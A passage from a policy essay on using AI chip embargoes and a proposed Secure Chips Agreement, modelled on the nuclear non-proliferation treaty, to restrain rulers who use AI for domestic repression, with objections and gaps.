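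Political scientists explain some wars similarly, arguing that a declining state attacks because it can't trust a rising one to keep today's bargain. An embargoed ruler could strike early without invading anyone. He might seize foreign-owned data centres in his country or stop exporting a mineral. He might also arrest every organiser he could find while he still had all his drones, so that he would need fewer later, in which case a cutoff meant to protect his subjects could start with the worst repression they had seen.

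This danger depends partly on how fast the ruler's computing power declines. A ruler whose chips will last ten years has time to look for other suppliers and little reason to panic. One whose accelerators would all stop when a licence expired next month might act at once. Locks built into the chips would therefore strengthen a supplier's threat but leave less time to negotiate. An ordinary embargo works more slowly and might lead the ruler to hire human police again, who could refuse his orders, without any supplier having to demand it.

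### The Secure Chips Agreement

Some of these problems would be smaller if suppliers set their conditions before a crisis. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to a country that fails to meet international safeguards. Members of the new agreement would likewise refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not meet AI safeguards. A new International AI Agency would help set the safeguards and check compliance.

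The members would begin by giving each advanced chip a unique identity and recording its owners in a registry. They would then introduce random audits, and later add security features to the chips. They would withhold chips from countries outside the system only after taking these steps. A country that later met the conditions could ask them to reconsider.

This would help with several of the difficulties above. A ruler would know in advance what he had to do, and an agency would judge whether he had done it, so his suppliers could not easily invent new demands. Suppliers would be less afraid of losing business to each other, the fear that led Toshiba to sell. Belfield thinks only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea need to take part. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the main nuclear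 goods under export control.

Belfield lists three objections. The agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic production, it would divide countries into those that are allowed advanced AI and those that are not, and it could increase tension with China. Belfield answers that export controls already create the incentive to smuggle, and that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access. The second objection has since become more serious. Belfield predicted that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent limits on their chips, and both now have less reason to accept a common standard because they have obtained large numbers of chips through separate deals with Washington.

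The claim that advanced chips are "hard to stockpile" because they go out of date quickly is also weak. It holds for a company that wants to train the best model in the world, but a ruler can police his country with old chips. He could join the agreement, buy 60,000 accelerators, leave, and use them for 27 years if he lost 4 per cent a year. North Korea did something similar with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, announcing its withdrawal in 2003 and testing a bomb three years later.

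*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues against any formal successor to CoCom because one would force countries such as South Korea to choose openly between the United States and China, and some might refuse to join. The article also warns against using such a body to punish human rights violations, because members find it harder to agree the further the controls stray from military technology. An agreement aimed at AI-ruled states would have to punish such violations.

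Belfield's safeguards are meant to stop countries from developing dangerous AI in an unsafe or insecure way. A ruler could train his models carefully, protect them from theft, open his data centres to inspectors and still use them to watch his population. To prevent that, the agreement would need a condition on policing, such as a rule that human officers must approve any use of force. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have great difficulty checking whether an officer was free to withhold approval.
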